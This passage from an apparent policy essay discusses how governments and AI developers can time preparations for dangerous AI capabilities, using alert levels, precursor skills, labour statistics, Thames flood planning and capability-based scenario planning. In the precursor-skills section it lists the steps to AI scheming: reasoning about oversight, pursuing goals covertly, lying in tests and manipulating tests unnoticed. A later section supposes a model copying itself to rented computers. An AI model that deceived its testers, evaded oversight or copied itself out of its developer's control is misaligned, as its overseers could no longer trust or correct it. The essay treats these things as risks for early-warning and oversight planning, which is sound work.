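Nobody can say exactly whether the forecast came true, because it didn't define an event, but CyberScoop's version was fairly accurate. Kimi K3's developer planned to publish the model's weights five weeks after the statement. But an organisation that needed nine months to patch its systems and started on the day of the statement would not finish until late March 2027.

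The agencies did not need a precise trigger to ask for better cyber resilience, because it is mostly worthwhile however AI capabilities develop. A warning from five governments can also help a security manager get a budget approved. But the statement did not set a date for any particular action or provide money for it, so a finance director could agree with the statement and still put off the spending until next year.

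### American orders in June 2026

The 2 June executive order that set up the American clearinghouse for software flaws also directs agencies to develop a secret process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to EM360Tech. The process would help prepare for future models, and a government could later use the measurements as triggers for action. Under the order, no particular result automatically restricts a developer, and the framework that officials are asked to design is voluntary.

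Later that month the Commerce Department used much stronger powers, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, calls the national security concerns behind the order "undefined".

The order applied to models that already existed, so it was not preparation for a future capability. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether officials had seen a particular ability, suspected one or had some other concern. They also can't tell what Anthropic would have had to prove to get the order lifted. Foreign companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software lost access, as did any attackers. With a plan agreed on beforehand, the government could have exempted such defenders or at least given them notice.

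### How the cases compare

Time gained in the table is the period between the first public forecast or protective step and the release, confirmation or rival model that made it matter. Developers may have started earlier in private.

| Case | Written forecast | Stated trigger | Action agreed beforehand | Time gained | Rule for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology (2025) | Yes, without a date or probability | High level, applied as a precaution | Yes | About three months of practice on o3 | None announced |
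| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity (December 2025 to February 2026) | Yes, without a date or probability | Assume that each new model could be High | In outline | Eight weeks | None announced |
| OpenAI, Astra (August to September 2026) | No, it answered test results | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Partly | 25 days before confirmation | Partly: new security requirements |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Yes, a "substantial probability" | Could not rule out the threshold | Yes, but narrowed shortly before | About three months | Partly: later tests could clear the model |
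| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Only about rivals' models | No | No | A few months to a year for defenders | None announced |
| Anthropic, delayed pretraining (November 2026) | Yes, in general terms | No | No | At least six weeks | Partly: a review in January |
| Five Eyes statement (June 2026) | Yes, "months" | No | No, general advice | About five weeks before Kimi K3's planned release of weights | None |
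| US order on two Anthropic models (June 2026) | None published | None published | None published | Unclear | Unclear |

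## What to do when the forecast is too weak

Credible forecasts of when a threshold will be crossed may differ by ten years, or come from people with no checkable record. The cost-loss rule then helps little, because the probability could be on either side of the trigger. A planner can still act when a test result comes close to the threshold, when models gain a skill they would need to cross it, or when harm starts to appear in statistics. A planner can also choose preparations that would help in many futures. These methods depend less on forecasts than a probability trigger does, but they still require some.

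### Acting at an alert level below the threshold

A developer or government can set an alert level below the capability threshold and start preparing when a model reaches it. The level has to be low enough to leave time to finish preparing before the model reaches the threshold, even if the model passes the alert level the day after a test and nobody notices until the next one.

Let T be the threshold, i the interval between tests, w the time the work takes, and d the time in which the capability doubles. In the worst case, the capability grows for i + w before the work is finished, which multiplies it by 2^((i + w)/d). To finish before models reach the threshold, the planner needs

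alert level = T / 2^((i + w)/d)

Suppose the capability doubles every four months and testers measure it every three months. If the safeguards are ready to switch on, the alert level is T/2^(3/4), or 59 per cent of the threshold T. If the safeguards take six months to build, the alert level is T/2^(9/4), or 21 per cent. In that second case, with a threshold of 20-hour tasks, work on the safeguards would have to start when models can do tasks of about four hours.

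| Doubling time | No work needed | Six months of work | Nine months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 77% | 46% | 35% |
| 4 months | 59% | 21% | 13% |
| 2 months | 35% | 4% | 2% |

The margin therefore depends on a growth forecast, although the rule seems to need only a measurement. AISI first estimated that capability on cyber tasks doubled every eight months. A planner who relied on that estimate and needed six months for the work would have set the alert level at 46 per cent. If the capability actually doubled every four months, models would reach the threshold four and a half months after passing the alert level, and the work could finish up to four and a half months late.

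The hypothetical health ministry would have had the same problem with its nine-month patching programme. If it watches closed models, it can subtract their four-month lead, leaving 3 + 9 − 4 = 8 months to cover. With the earlier adjustment for success rate, three successes in ten on AISI's 20-hour range imply a 50 per cent time horizon of about 8.6 hours.

With a four-month doubling time, the alert level is just over two hours (8.6/4). GPT-5 passed that in August 2025, so the ministry would have finished in May 2026, more than two months before Kimi K3's weights were due. But METR's published doubling time in August 2025 was 196 days, which puts the alert level at 3.6 hours. The ministry would then have waited for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and finished about a month late. Even that result overstates how well the method would have worked, because AISI did not publish its four-month figure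 for the lead until July 2026.

Developers have used margins of this kind, usually measured in compute rather than months. The 2023 Anthropic policy described earlier set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required a test after every fourfold increase. By that rule alone, a model just below the alert level could grow fourfold before its next test, leaving only a further 1.5-fold increase (6/4) in which to finish the safeguards. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (an assumed rate), that remaining margin would last about two months. The policy also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month one to six months.

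In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 the company added an "alert threshold" to its early-warning tests. A model that passes it might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025 without reaching the dangerous level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The framework doesn't give a growth rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time the alert threshold allows.

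An alert level works only if the capability rises slowly enough for someone to notice when it reaches that level. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so no alert level on that test would have given warning. The formula also needs a scale on which growth is fairly steady, such as task length. A score of 59 per cent on a set of hacking challenges does not mean a model is 59 per cent of the way to the threshold.

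### Watching for skills that have to come first

Some abilities depend on others, as opening a vault with a lockpick depends on being able to handle one. Pistillo and Stix borrow this idea in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents develop. They call precursory capabilities "but for" skills and arrange them in zones that lead up to a red line, the point at which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

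Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. In simplified form, the model would have to be able to:

1. reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it;
2. reason that others have oversight of it, which may constrain it;
3. reason that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals;
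4. pursue goals covertly and lie about its abilities or goals in tests;
5. do the same under strong oversight;
6. manipulate tests without anyone noticing.

Under their proposal, developers would tell a body such as AISI when internal tests first find one of these skills, instead of waiting until release. The government would then have whatever time the remaining steps take.

Finding that a model lacks a necessary skill is stronger evidence than finding that it has one. If the third skill really is necessary, a model without it cannot scheme, and a regulator can relax for now. If the model has the skill, the regulator knows that one obstacle is gone but not how long the others will last. In this case they did not last long. Pistillo and Stix published their chain in December 2024, and a month later Pistillo named scheming as one of the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI's newer models had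 revealed.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; first published in 2021) offers a way to choose which skills to watch. Organisers ask experts what current AI cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts answer from their own work, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones to show which ones make others possible. A milestone becomes a canary, or early warning sign, if many arrows lead out of it or if later milestones cannot be reached without it.

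Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts. In one part of their map, a system that can form and manipulate abstract concepts can then reason about things it cannot observe, such as another person's intentions, and this helps it reason about causes. They chose reasoning about unobservable things as one of three candidate canaries. If testers found a model that reliably inferred intentions from a scene, then according to the map, causal reasoning would be likely to follow.

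Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows between capabilities themselves, as an illustration, and these are the weakest part of the method. They suggest consulting specialists in child development and animal cognition, who know the order in which living things acquire skills, but AI models need not follow that order. Sarma and colleagues describe a "jagged" frontier, on which a system may write expert code but fail at elementary physical reasoning, or produce fluent prose but struggle with arithmetic. If a model can reach the dangerous ability without first acquiring the skill chosen as a canary, that skill will give no warning.

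In their other illustration, they supposed that clumsy chatbots were holding back campaigns to manipulate voters, and that progress in sentiment analysis (judging the emotion in a text) might be a sign that better chatbots were coming. Large language models then improved at conversation, grammar and sentiment analysis more or less together, because they learned all three from the same training. A regulator watching sentiment analysis would have had little warning before chatbots improved.

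Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary may give no time to prepare, and that a good map could speed up research by showing people what to work on next. They would still set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they think missing an important skill is worse than monitoring a few irrelevant ones. A low bar is reasonable for monitoring, but a government should want better evidence before it releases money in response to a canary.

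Agreeing on the list could also take too long. Pistillo concedes that an international standard usually takes about three years, which is nine doublings if task length doubles every four months. He suggests that companies start with what they already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and leave the formal standard for later.

Planners can check a proposed chain of capabilities against existing models. If the chain puts moving between machines on a network before taking control of the network, testers can check whether any of the last ten models did the second without the first. They can also measure the time between the two. The link is no use as a warning if any model broke the order, and it may still fail for the next model even if none did.

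### Waiting for measured effects

A government can wait to see some harms before it acts on them. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, would use different evidence for different kinds of policy. They would base security measures on what models have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone is selling access to it. They would base labour policy mainly on measured job losses, wages and productivity.

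The distinction makes sense because job losses usually build up over years and a government can compensate people for them, which it cannot do for the victims of an epidemic. Governments also receive regular labour statistics, whereas victims of AI-assisted attacks often do not know that the attacker used AI.

American unemployment insurance already has a trigger of this kind, which doesn't require anyone to forecast a recession. A state must offer extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5 per cent and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. But this measure counts only people who qualify for benefits, which excludes graduates who have never had a job. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, as the payroll records described earlier suggest, the trigger could miss much of the effect.

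Sarma and colleagues warn that governments still need to prepare for harm while they wait to see it. Retraining programmes, better unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs can take years of legislation and administration, so governments have to build them in advance. The margin formula shows why. In an invented example, AI eliminates 20,000 jobs in the year when officials first detect the effect, the yearly loss doubles every year, and a retraining programme takes three years to set up. By the time it opens, the yearly loss is 160,000. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining may not help much if jobs disappear quickly across many occupations, because there may be too few new jobs to train people for.

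A government can pass the law and build the offices now, and tie the start of payments to the statistics. It then commits most of the money only if the harm appears, but it still needs some forecast to decide how large the programme should be.

Sarma and colleagues are also sceptical of automatic "trip wires". AI models have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute what they mean when the time comes, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They prefer to use indicators to decide when to reassess. In one of their examples, if an AI system completed several-week software projects on its own, any plan that assumes slow progress would need revising.

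Their history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Nobody had attached an action to the examinations, so it is no surprise that nothing happened when models passed them. A trigger agreed in advance is meant to prevent disputes at the moment of decision, as Valencia showed. The objection is stronger when a measure is expensive and irreversible. For such measures, a trigger could commit the government to a formal review with a deadline and a published answer, which is weaker than requiring action but stronger than only tracking an indicator.

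### Keeping options open on the Thames

Flood planners in London must make decisions that last a century without knowing how far the sea will rise. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) puts the possible rise at up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under a high climate scenario. Building for the worst case now might waste billions, but planners who waited for certainty could not finish in time.

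Flood planners use a method called adaptive pathways. They work out several sequences of measures and the conditions under which each would stop being adequate. They carry out the steps needed soon and put off choosing between later steps until the last date that still leaves time to build. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the plan that the agency and its partners published in 2012 as a set of possible pathways with a framework for switching between them.

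The lead time for the Thames Barrier, whose gates close to keep high tides out of central London, is about 30 years. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets 2040 as the deadline for choosing a long-term option and 2070 for having it in place. The agency is keeping seven options open until it chooses. In 2012 it favoured two, an upgrade of the existing barrier or a new one at Long Reach. A later review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, so an early commitment would have been based on an advantage that has since shrunk.

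The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and the people and property on the flood plain. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten, as Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains. The ten-year review led to these changes:

| Step | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
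| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The date for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier moved 15 years earlier, and the official explanations differ. In its press release, the Environment Agency cited accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. But according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had assumed, and the reason to act earlier was that the barrier was closing more often. If it closes too often, according to the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, engineers cannot maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. With higher walls upstream, operators can let more high tides through and close the barrier less often.

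The number of closures is a good indicator because it measures both the strength of the hazard and the strain on the defence. A hospital's equivalent would be its backlog of unpatched software flaws, which can grow to a dangerous size even if AI advances exactly as fast as forecast.

Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency has to secure land for flood defences it may not build for decades, and it expects the Thames Estuary 2100 plan to cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100. *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* reports that the estimate has risen by around 50 per cent since 2012 because of inflation, defences that deteriorated faster than expected, and better knowledge of the existing system.

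The approach suits the Thames because the sea rises slowly compared with the time needed to build a wall. When the upstream deadline moved 15 years earlier, the agency still had 27 years left. Suppose the invented ministry must replace its old scanners by January 2029 and needs 18 months to do so. It can put off the decision until July 2027 and meanwhile reserve a place in a supplier's queue, as the agency reserves land. But if a review in December 2026 brings the deadline forward to April 2028, the ministry would have needed to decide by October 2026, two months before the review.

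More frequent reviews would help. The agency checks its indicators every five years, a sixth of the 30-year lead time for its decision. At the same ratio, the ministry would review its nine-month patching programme every six weeks.

### Preparing for many futures without ranking them

Defence planners often prepare for a range of possible wars without deciding which is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach, called capability-based planning, to AI emergencies. They use "capability" to mean something a government can do, such as cutting off access to a deployed model.

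One objection to ranking AI risks by likelihood is that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when they might occur, and even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as described. Preparations designed for one scenario often fail in another, as Britain's influenza plans did against COVID-19. Limits such as the two-year horizon of Britain's risk register can also exclude the least familiar dangers.

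Some argue that when a forecast is too weak, it is easier to ask what a government could do about an event than how likely the event is. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers in a commercial data centre. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal power would let it shut the computers down. They don't need to know whether the chance of this happening is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

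The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI in biology and AI in cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that happen to worry them, Mengesha and colleagues vary three yes-or-no features in each class, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, they ask whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This precaution is sensible because 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from it.

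Raters then take each capability and each scenario and ask:

- Would the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be, on a scale of one to three?
- How much harm would using it do to others, on the same scale?

A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least somewhat without severe side effects. A "decisive-only" rule counts only those in which it would change the course of the crisis. Another rule is limited to the most severe scenarios and to capabilities with no substitute.

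In the pilot, most rules ranked the measures in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top, so a government could start on them before it had settled how cautious to be. The decisive-only rule was the exception, because co-ordination helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely stops a crisis by itself. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model rose to 32 per cent, the highest figure.

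The raters also judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities they examined generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government with 11 might still fail. These results are provisional because the full list has 65 capabilities, and the research team assigned the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative, and the pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that the results are correct.

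Some of their advice takes so little effort that it is worth following almost regardless of the ratings. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts at AI developers, software suppliers and foreign regulators. In past emergencies, including WannaCry, governments built such networks during the crisis.

### Why costly preparations still need probabilities

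A ministry can name a lead official for every emergency it can imagine, but it cannot fund projects as large as a vaccine factory, a reserve data centre or a retraining system for all of them. When preparations compete for the same money, the government has to judge how likely each is to be useful.

Leaving out probabilities does not avoid this judgement. Mengesha and colleagues admit that if every scenario counts equally, the mix of scenarios in the library becomes a hidden set of weights. If the library has eight scenarios in each of four classes, cyberattacks get a quarter of the weight. Adding eight more cyberattack scenarios raises that share to 40 per cent (16 of 40), even though nobody has learned anything new about cyberattacks.

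The same problem appears when they compare their library with the British government's scenarios. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reports that the Government Office for Science published five scenarios to help officials make policy that works in different futures. Every crisis in the library could happen in at least two of the five, but most fit "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". A government that planned from the library would in effect be assuming fast progress.

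Mengesha and colleagues also accept that their ratings rank priorities but do not set a budget, and that the method cannot determine when to invest. An official who knows that containment matters more than co-ordination still does not know whether to spend £10 million or £1 billion on containment, or whether to start this year.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a common argument for acting on a weak forecast could justify almost any expense. The argument is that governments should prepare for AI because preparing too little is so much worse than preparing too much. But money spent on a remote danger can't be spent on present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones or hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

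Rough probabilities are often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can spend 100 million on either a stock of medical supplies, which would save 10 billion in a biological attack, or standby repair teams, which would save 1 billion in a nationwide cyberattack. By the cost-loss rule, the supplies are worth buying if the chance of a biological attack is above 1 per cent, and the repair teams if the chance of a cyberattack is above 10 per cent. The repair teams are the better purchase only if a cyberattack is more than ten times as likely as a biological attack, so a rough estimate of their relative likelihood may be enough to choose between them.

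Officials who cannot agree on either probability may still agree on that ratio. If their estimates of it range from 20 to 50, they can choose the repair teams, provided they also think the chance of a cyberattack is above 10 per cent. If the estimates range from two to 50, the choice depends on a forecast they do not have. They could then split the money, if half a stock and half a team would each be useful, or buy only what is needed in both emergencies, such as backup power for hospitals.
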